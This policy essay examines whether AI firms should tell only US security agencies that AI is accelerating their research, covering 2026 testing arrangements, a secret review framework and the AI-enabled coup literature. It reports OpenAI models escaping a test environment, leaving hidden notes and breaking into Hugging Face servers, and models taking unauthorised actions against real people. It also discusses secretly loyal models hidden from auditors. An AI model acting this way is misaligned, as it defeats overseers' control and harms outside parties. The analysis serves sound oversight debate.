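# Telling security agencies, but not legislatures or the public, that AI is speeding up AI research

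## What security agencies, Congress and the public were told in 2026

AI companies use their own models to do part of their AI research, and this can speed the research up. A company in this position could tell only the government's security agencies, meaning its intelligence, defence and cybersecurity bodies, and leave legislators and the public uninformed. Critics fear that this would give a few officials too much power, while defenders think that wider disclosure would help foreign rivals. The public record for 2026 mostly concerns what new models can do, not how fast companies' research is moving, but it shows who in the United States tends to hear about new models first.

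### Spring: testing agreements and closed briefings

At the start of 2026, the US government already had a regular way to test AI models before their public release, through the Commerce Department's civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024, under an earlier name, CAISI had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service later pointed out to members of Congress, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier company.

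Congress had no such channel and relied on briefings. In April, staff of the House Homeland Security Committee attended two classified sessions, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI, on models with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious software flaws. OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. A committee aide told Axios that the sessions covered the consequences for critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*). OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees and the White House that week. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on what its models could do and what that meant for national security.

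Legislators heard from both companies fairly early, but later than the executive branch did. Axios counted the April session among the first in which lawmakers had heard from the big AI companies about the cyber threats their new models posed. By then, both companies were already arranging access to the models for federal agencies.

CAISI expanded its testing on 5 May by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described the work in unusual detail in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see the worst a model could do. Evaluators from other parts of government could take part,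 and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. A spokesperson told Axios that the older arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section describing the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

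Also in May, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched Anthropic executives demonstrate Mythos live. An aide told Government Executive that it was one of the first such demonstrations for Congress (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*). Members asked about Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, including whether a legal dispute with the Defense Department was affecting talks on the use of its models at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends federal networks. CISA reportedly lacked full access to Mythos, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified systems, had access.

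Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Politico that he and the chairman, Tom Cotton, had heard about the Mythos model from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. In this case, the security agency knew about the model before the senators did and decided what to tell them.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order that turned these loose arrangements into a scheme. Section 3 is the operative part.

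Subsection (a) directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the defence department. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has a consultative role in designing the scheme but no named role in deciding which models it covers. Four weeks earlier, NIST had called CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing.

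Subsection (b) orders a voluntary framework, which officials were to design with developers within 60 days. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", subject to terms on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The company and the government choose these partners together, and the partners receive the model early so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The government therefore gets access first, then the partners, then everyone else, although news reports usually describe the 30 days as a window before public release.

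Subsection (c) bars officials from reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A company that declines to take part does not violate the order. The Congressional Research Service listed voluntary participation as a possible gap in the scheme, along with criteria that might be too narrow and a review period that might be too short.

This drafting is poorly suited to disclosing AI-driven acceleration, meaning faster AI research at a company because its own AI systems do part of the work. The benchmark measures cyber capability, so a model that did much of a laboratory's research but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, and a model that a company keeps for its own researchers has no release date. The company could still bring such a model forward voluntarily, since the framework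 extends to models under development, but section 3 contains no request that it report how it is using the model in the meantime, and no provision for a report to Congress.

The order was public, so anyone could learn that a classified threshold existed. Scholars of government secrecy call this shallow secrecy, meaning that outsiders know there is a secret but not what it is. Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, which told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

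### June: CAISI goes quiet and a senator speaks

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the new order into effect. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, as Gizmodo noted in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded to the report on 26 June by writing to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) supported the NSA's role in assessing models but asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

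The directive has never become public, but its apparent effect is better documented. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is harder to judge how much the public lost, because the two CAISI evaluations that Budd cited both dealt with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and the early agreements with American companies included no promise to publish.

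On 11 June, two days after the Journal's story, Warner said publicly at a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that it took hours where one might have expected weeks. He gave General Rudd as his source. CAISI would probably not have been free to publish this. On 23 June a US official gave a narrower account in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an Associated Press report. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing critical software. The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

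The two accounts differ considerably. Finding a flaw in a classified system is alarming, but breaking in is a further step that may fail. Neither account can be treated as first-hand, because Warner was repeating what an agency head had told him and the official spoke anonymously. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. Both accounts say that the exercise took place, that it involved highly sensitive government systems and that the model took hours to find something. The official's account is the safer one to rely on, while Warner's is a stronger claim that remains unconfirmed.

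The test became public when a legislator who had learned of it from the NSA mentioned it in an open hearing of a banking committee, and the press followed up. Neither the company nor any agency announced it.

### Late June and July: OpenAI in Washington

Acting on what it knew, the White House imposed an export control order on Anthropic in mid-June and later that month asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. A source told Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, that the company and the administration both regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request. When it released its new models to the general public in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during its discussions with the administration, but he did not say what they were (Smillie 2026,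 *Sam Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Customers therefore knew that officials had influenced the product but could not find out how.

On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the software vulnerability clearinghouse that another section of the June order had called for. The White House did not name any participating companies or give any terms.

Altman, who had already visited Capitol Hill in early June, returned to Washington at the end of July. He planned to brief both the administration and lawmakers on a new family of models, including its effects on work, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* that he planned to show the administration a model that had disproved the Erdős unit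 distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, and teams of agents that carry out business tasks together. He also planned to cover the model's tendency to get round its own safeguards.

That last item was no longer confidential. Earlier in July, OpenAI models under internal testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman was due to see Warner within days of the breach. *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (PYMNTS, 2026) confirmed that he met lawmakers on 29 July, and *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (The American Bazaar, 2026) lists the subjects as new models, the breach, regulation and future oversight. The detailed accounts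 are mostly previews, which establish what OpenAI intended to present to the White House but give much less evidence of whether legislators received the same presentation.

The public eventually learned a good deal about the breach, but only after a delay. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released their own analysis the same day. At a security conference in early August, OpenAI researchers had traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. Outsiders had no reason to ask about the behaviour until it reached another company's servers about two months later.

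### August: a framework for those in the room

The White House met the order's deadline. Its "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" is dated 31 July, and on 4 August officials went through it with companies at a staff-level meeting. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the administration did not intend to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Only participating companies would see the details.

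Accounts of the framework's contents come from people briefed on that meeting, chiefly through Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*. They said a covered model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would share the work. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, rather than early-stage ones.

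That last piece of guidance matters for research acceleration because the models most likely to be speeding up a company's research are the ones its staff use internally, perhaps months before any launch. A review that starts with nearly finished products will reach them late, or never if the company does not release them.

One leaked provision, however, might restrict internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model inside the company. Axios reported that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", without saying whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to suggest that a company's own staff would lose some access to their model while the government examined it, though the phrase could equally refer to government staff. Nolan called internal deployment a blind spot in many earlier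 governance proposals. Even on Nolan's reading, the restriction would last at most 30 days and would not itself require the company to disclose what the model had been doing before the review began.

Legislators do not appear to have received the text. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, alleged in its *Complaint* (2026) on 1 September that neither the public nor Congress had seen the rules. Press accounts are consistent with this allegation. None mentions a legislator at the August meeting or a copy going to a committee, and some members of Congress were among those demanding a more open arrangement.

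The scheme was in use by early September, when Altman called the administration's voluntary review of Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model, a "productive process" in an interview (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability.

### Autumn: the government declines to publish

In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages in response to Protect Democracy's lawsuit. Marcus (2026) covered the disclosure in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, subtitled "Very partly". The government did not go on to release the framework. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*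 reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. One record is the seven-page framework, and another is a seven-page draft executive order from May. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared to receive a covered model before release. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving recipients before they had finished writing the rules. They drew the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

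The stated grounds for secrecy are also odd. Among other exemptions, the government invoked the one for classified national security information, and wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But in August a White House official had reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, adding that this did not oblige anyone to "broadcast" it. Perhaps someone classified the document afterwards, or only parts of it qualify. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the point, and the framework remained unpublished.

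Foreign governments were also finding it harder to get access to new AI models. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed the story, which was based on a senior administration official and one other person. The stated purpose was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so it is uncertain whether the companies complied.

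The request matters to the public as well as to the British government. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its evaluations. Because CAISI had stopped publishing, the institute had become one of the few official sources for Americans on how American models behaved. If its access is delayed, its reports will probably be delayed too.

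By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its position was less certain. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News.

### Whether anyone disclosed research acceleration

In 2026, members and staff of the House Homeland Security Committee attended classified briefings and saw Mythos in use, the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee heard from the NSA director, and other committees heard from OpenAI. Companies and officials largely chose the timing, audience and content, and none of the reports mentions a legal duty to hold these meetings. They were mostly about cyber capability. A legislator who wanted to know how fast a company's research was moving would have had to think to ask, with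 no guarantee of an answer.

The announcements, court filings and press reports cited here show companies telling security agencies about their models' capabilities in general, and about hacking ability in particular. None shows a company telling the agencies that its own models were speeding up its AI research.

OpenAI came closest to raising the subject in public. On 3 June, the day after Trump signed the order, it published a blueprint for regulation in which it asked for more oversight of recursive self-improvement, the process by which models improve themselves while a company is still building them. Bloomberg's account, in Claims Journal (2026), presents this as a policy request and gives no figure for how far the process had gone at OpenAI. The July presentation to the White House included original scientific research, but the example was a theorem in geometry. Constantin also reported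 that OpenAI's legal, finance and recruiting departments ran more than 85 per cent of their AI work through agents, which is evidence of internal deployment, but in departments that do no AI research.

CAISI's testers might have drawn their own conclusions from the unreleased models they examined, but testing a model only shows what it can do under test conditions. To measure how much AI was speeding up research, an agency would also need to know how much of the company's research the model was doing, how much computing power it was using, and how quickly results arrived compared with the year before. Neither NIST's description of the agreements nor the leaked account of the framework mentions this kind of information.

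This silence is only weak evidence that no company made such a disclosure. Classified briefings leave few public traces, and the Mythos exercise might have stayed unknown if Warner had not mentioned it. A company could have told the NSA in confidence during the year how fast its research was moving, and Executive Order 14409 would not have required anyone to tell Congress.

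## The case for telling only the security agencies

Some people defend an arrangement in which a company tells the NSA and nobody has to tell Congress, but few of them argue openly for keeping the information from legislators. Most argue that the security agencies must know, without saying whether legislators should. The case for telling only the agencies therefore has to draw on what officials do as well as on what their allies write.

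### Secrecy, speed and an elected president

Supporters of telling only the security agencies argue first that wider disclosure would help foreign rivals. If a company's models do much of its research, its lead may widen every month, and a foreign government that found this out would have good reason to steal the models or speed up its own programme. Even without technical details, knowing that the approach works would greatly help that government decide what to fund. On this view, AI-driven acceleration is more like a weapons programme than a product, and states do not normally disclose the progress of their weapons programmes.

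The fullest written version of this case is *Under the Radar*, published after the events of June 2026 by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. It covers "undisclosed models", which a company has finished training but only its own staff know about and use. The institute estimated that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the best public ones, and wrote that companies were using the best of them to speed up AI research. It cited Anthropic's report that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as their average before 2025, with AI writing more than 80 per cent of it. Code is a loose measure of research, since a laboratory can write more of it without learning anything faster. But the institute's worry does not depend on the exact figure. It argued that a foreign power that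 stole such a model would have better tools for hacking and biological weapons than the Americans defending against them.

The security agencies seem a natural choice for a company with such a model to tell, because they have cleared staff, secure buildings and long practice at keeping secrets. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, described the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe the best models for weaknesses and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. But the agencies' own defences are imperfect. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that in November the CIA and at least two other spy agencies found that a breach had exposed some of their unclassified information, though officials said classified material was not at risk.

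The executive can also move quickly. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic on 12 June, after officials reportedly learned that users could get round the safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models, and Anthropic responded by cutting off everybody. Two weeks later the department let selected partners back in, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable, the public version. Congress could hardly have imposed, loosened and lifted a restriction in 18 days. But this is a reason to tell the executive first, not to tell it alone. Officials could have acted on 12 June and, without losing any time, informed the intelligence committees, which oversee the intelligence agencies for the House and Senate, the next day.

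Defenders of this view would let the president decide what to do with the information, who commands the armed forces, appoints the heads of the agencies and answers to voters for the country's safety. The America First Policy Institute wrote that the government has a "sacred responsibility" to put the security of Americans first. The public does not elect a company's directors, who answer to its shareholders. But voters can only judge a president on what they know. If the acceleration stays secret, they may learn of a bad decision only after it has done its damage, and a second-term president cannot run again.

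The most persuasive argument for telling only the security agencies is that the likely alternative is often telling no one. The America First Policy Institute pointed out that the government had no view into Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because the company had never released a model. More generally, thousands of employees may be using a system that no official knows exists. If a company tells the NSA, at least one outside body learns of the system and has some power to intervene, so it is hard to argue that the country would be safer if the company told no one.

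That comparison shows why the agencies should know, but it doesn't explain why legislatures and the public shouldn't. The best reason is that disclosure is currently voluntary. A company that expects its disclosures to reach several congressional committees, and then perhaps the press, may disclose less, and Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to make it disclose more. Officials would then have to keep disclosures confidential to learn anything. This is a serious argument while disclosure remains voluntary, but it loses most of its force if a law requires companies to report.

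### Plans for a partnership

The best-known plan, now mostly of historical interest, comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that AI systems would take over AI research within a few years and compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less. He thought no start-up could protect such work from Chinese spies, and he expected the US government to draw the leading laboratories into a national project at secure sites by about 2027 or 2028. Only the project's cleared staff and the officials above them would then know how fast the research was moving. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to fund the project, but voting on funding would not by itself tell members how quickly AI systems were improving one another.

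No such project existed by early December 2026, and the companies were still private competitors, but the executive had taken on part of the role that Aschenbrenner foresaw. VandeHei, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and mostly approved of it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the voluntary framework. Legislators do not seem to have received even the final text.

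Also in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all mental work. The comparison with the atomic bomb project suggests extreme secrecy. But the commission, which Congress created to advise it, recommended that Congress itself establish and fund the programme. Legislators would therefore have known from the start that the programme existed, even if few learned what it had achieved.

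Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, later gave more detail about who inside such a project should learn what. The paper took no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, but looked at how to make a centralised project less dangerous. Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or a model showed a capability on a specified list. The reports would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, and separate internal audit and risk monitoring teams. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggested a channel modelled on CRITIC, a system the US government has used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical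 intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The same plan is one of the few that deal directly with AI-driven acceleration. The board would limit how much authority automated research systems could have, and oversight would have to increase as those systems sped up the work. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or block key decisions, including whether to train new models. Legislators would therefore create the main check on the project but would not receive the capability reports. If the board agreed with the executive, they could be left knowing little about the project. Hastings-Woodhouse also noted that the executive might be able to set up such a project by itself under the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to accept defence contracts, although it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially without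 the approval of Congress or the courts.

The America First Policy Institute's proposals are more modest and could take effect sooner. One would extend the voluntary framework to undisclosed models. Another would have the president require leading companies to give agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury access to a qualifying model as soon as it matched or beat the company's best existing model. The last would ask companies to report, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices on their undisclosed models. Those reports could include benchmark scores and how much computing power a company uses to run the models internally.

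Officials could learn something about acceleration from that last figure, since a company that gives a large share of its computers to an internal model is presumably getting useful work out of it. They would learn less from the proposals about what the model is doing and how much it speeds up the research, and the proposals depend on a benchmark that measures hacking. None of the three proposals names Congress as a recipient, though the institute did not argue for leaving Congress out. Adding one line to its proposal would let the monthly reports go to the intelligence committees.

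### The encryption findings of December 2026

The strongest real example of telling the government first comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. The example concerns what models can do in mathematics, and none of the companies presented it as a disclosure about the pace of AI research. But it has the features that defenders of secrecy care about: a dangerous discovery, foreign rivals who would want it, and a public that could do little with the details.

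According to VandeHei, the private conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies complied.

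On 2 December the government made part of this public. The NSA published a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, announcing that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several common encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. Until then the government had been working to a slower timetable. An order Trump signed in June gave agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish.

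Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. It said the companies had "promptly reported" them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings did not affect the new post-quantum standards, and that they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the administration's AI task force, called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential" to national security.

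Much of this supports the case for going to the agencies first. If the companies had published their mathematics in the summer, attackers could have started working with it at once, while defenders would have needed years to upgrade their systems. The NSA had the expertise to judge the findings. It also issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected, so it did not keep the findings secret for as long as it could have.

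However, the companies also told CAISI, a civilian body, as well as the security agencies. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, said his company had received a briefing. Eight technology companies endorsed the new guidance on the day it came out, which suggests that officials had spoken to them beforehand. Whether anyone told legislators, and when, is still unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI referred only to "the US government", and VandeHei named the NSA and CAISI without mentioning Congress. The intelligence committees may have heard in the summer, shortly before the announcement, or at the same time as everyone else.

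Secrecy had drawbacks even in this favourable case. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read once they could. Anyone who sent sensitive data over vulnerable systems between the summer and December added to that store without knowing the danger had grown. These people had no say in the risk they bore, although a few months may not matter much when the migration takes years.

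The partial announcement then caused alarm. Caputo and colleagues described a week of seemingly mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Bitcoin's price plunged, and a US official told people they did not have to hoard food. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, blamed the lack of solid information. He observed in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, had issued one short statement naming no algorithms, and that the experts who knew more were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. Outsiders therefore tried to work out the secret from the few details they had. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that the discovery might be an attack on a common type of encryption that needs no quantum computer.

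Complete silence from the government would have left the systems exposed, because network operators cannot replace their encryption without hearing that they need to. A defender of secrecy could still argue that the government's mistake was to say anything, and the inference from the guidance does show that admitting to a discovery can give away part of its content. But Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, silence would have given less protection with each month that passed.

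The approach that worked in December was for the government to wait some months before admitting that the weaknesses existed, and to keep the methods of exploiting them secret even afterwards. Under the same approach, an AI company could keep its training methods and model weights secret, but after a short delay it would disclose that its models were doing a large part of its research and roughly how much faster the work was going.

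A long delay in disclosure would be harder to justify for faster AI research than for a weakness in encryption. Secrecy about an encryption weakness can end once operators have replaced the vulnerable systems and the danger has shrunk. Faster research has no equivalent repair, so officials waiting for a safe moment to reveal it could wait indefinitely. Network engineers can fix encryption, but legislators have to change the rules if research is outrunning them.

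The existence of the effort is also not much of a secret. OpenAI has publicly set itself the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic has published its figures on code. Foreign governments can read both. They do not know which methods work best or how large the gain has been. Of these, Congress would need to hear only the size of the gain.

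## The case that telling only the executive concentrates power

Under executive-only disclosure, a company tells the security agencies or the White House that its models are speeding up its AI research, but does not tell legislators or the public. Critics worry about what a few officials could do with that knowledge, and with the models, before anyone could stop them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of the danger. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Most of the argument against telling only the executive comes from this paper, although its subject is coups more broadly and it treats disclosure as one of many safeguards.

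### From faster research to unchecked power

Using AI to speed up AI research could give one company a lead over its rivals. If its models do most of its research, each better model speeds up work on the next, and rivals without such models fall further behind. Davidson and colleagues thought the leader could end up with systems that beat top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

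An AI company could also run many copies of a model that does expert research. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations per second, while estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If the model were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The estimate of copies is very rough and depends heavily on the assumption about efficiency, but even a million expert researchers would be far more than any company employs.

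Outsiders might not notice that AI was speeding up a company's research. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues pointed out that a company might make most of these gains through better software. It would not need the new data centres or large chip orders that usually reveal a big advance, and if it kept the models for its own staff, no product would show the public what they could do.

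Suppose the company now tells a few officials. The weakest step in the argument is the one from knowing about the model to being able to use it, because hearing that research is moving five times faster doesn't give an official access to the model doing the research. But the government can buy access, ask for it as part of a security review, or try to compel the company to provide it. The NSA had access to Mythos in 2026, and the presidential memorandum of that June was meant to spread such access across the national security agencies. Both facts show that the security agencies can get powerful models quickly, though neither concerns research acceleration or suggests a political purpose.

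Courts, legislators, rival companies and voters can react only to what they know about. A few months' delay in telling them matters little with most technologies, but it matters much more if a company can fit years of ordinary progress into those months. The people who know could then gain a large advantage before anyone else realises there is something to check.

Until now, anyone abusing a government's power has needed many people's help. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, and the country learned of all this the same evening. Davidson and colleagues cited this episode, along with research on soldiers who refused to join coups and employees who exposed their companies. American intelligence agencies have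 used secret powers in domestic politics before, as a Senate inquiry found in the 1970s, but they needed staff to do it. If AI systems do the hacking, analysis and planning, far fewer people will be able to refuse or leak.

Telling only the executive could go wrong even if nobody sets out to overthrow the government. Davidson and colleagues thought the most plausible cases would begin with someone seeking a much more moderate amount of power. They also suspected that many people would abuse such a capability only if they happened to control it, which is a reason to prevent the opportunity.

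### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identified three risk factors. One is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants who may withdraw their support, but AI systems could replace those people and obey one person unconditionally.

This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of their illustrations, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would slow the work. In another, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. In a third, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put the president's orders ahead of almost everything else, and the courts allow it.

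Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI systems, and it is hard to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. In a war or other emergency, officials may also install these systems before anyone has examined them properly.

Another risk factor is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. By early 2025, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. Planting a secret loyalty in a major model also took a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed.

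AI-driven acceleration weakens that protection. Once AI systems do the development work, a chief executive could tell them to plant the loyalty without any human engineer seeing it. The compromised models could then build successors with the same loyalty, which governments and armies might eventually buy. Auditors could miss the problem if their AI tools were weaker than the company's, or if the company did not let them see enough of the training data.

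The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where only a small group can use an AI capability that would help it gain or keep power. One company may pull far ahead of the others because of rising costs, faster research or a government decision to centralise development. Executives or officials may then keep the company's best model to themselves, citing security or productivity.

Telling only the executive is most relevant to the danger of exclusive access, which requires only that a few people can use a model that others cannot. The two kinds of loyalty, by contrast, become dangerous mainly once AI systems are working throughout the government and the armed forces. Exclusive access also makes those dangers worse. A president could ask the model how best to install loyal systems, and a company's chief executive could use the model's research skills to hide a secret loyalty from auditors.

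In Davidson and colleagues' most dramatic example, a government centralises AI development for national security, and the president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking tools for themselves. When the legislature opposes the president, he uses the tools to take over the army's robots and impose martial law. This could only happen if the army had replaced many of its soldiers with machines. In a slower version, a head of state uses exclusive access to advanced AI to run perfectly targeted election campaigns, choose which opponents to prosecute and find gaps in the constitution, until no institution can restrain him. The slower version is more relevant to judging secrecy now, because it relies on persuasion, legal analysis and hacking rather than robots.

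### The safeguards that Davidson and colleagues proposed

Some of their safeguards are rules for the AI systems, which should obey the law and refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI or bypass a company's security. Government systems should not serve a political party. Armed forces should use AI from several developers, and no single person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup.

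Other measures would make those rules hard to break. Independent teams would try to trick models into helping with a coup, and auditors would search the models, their training data and the code for hidden loyalties. Companies would log how their staff used the models and build security that even their most senior executives could not bypass.

The disclosure proposals go well beyond telling the executive. Companies would reveal what their models, including internal-only ones, can do, who is using them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Ideally they would publish all of this. Where publication would endanger national security or reveal trade secrets, they would still tell a significant number of their employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as government safety institutes and independent auditors. The auditors would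 check that the information was accurate and that the company had good reasons for whatever it left out.

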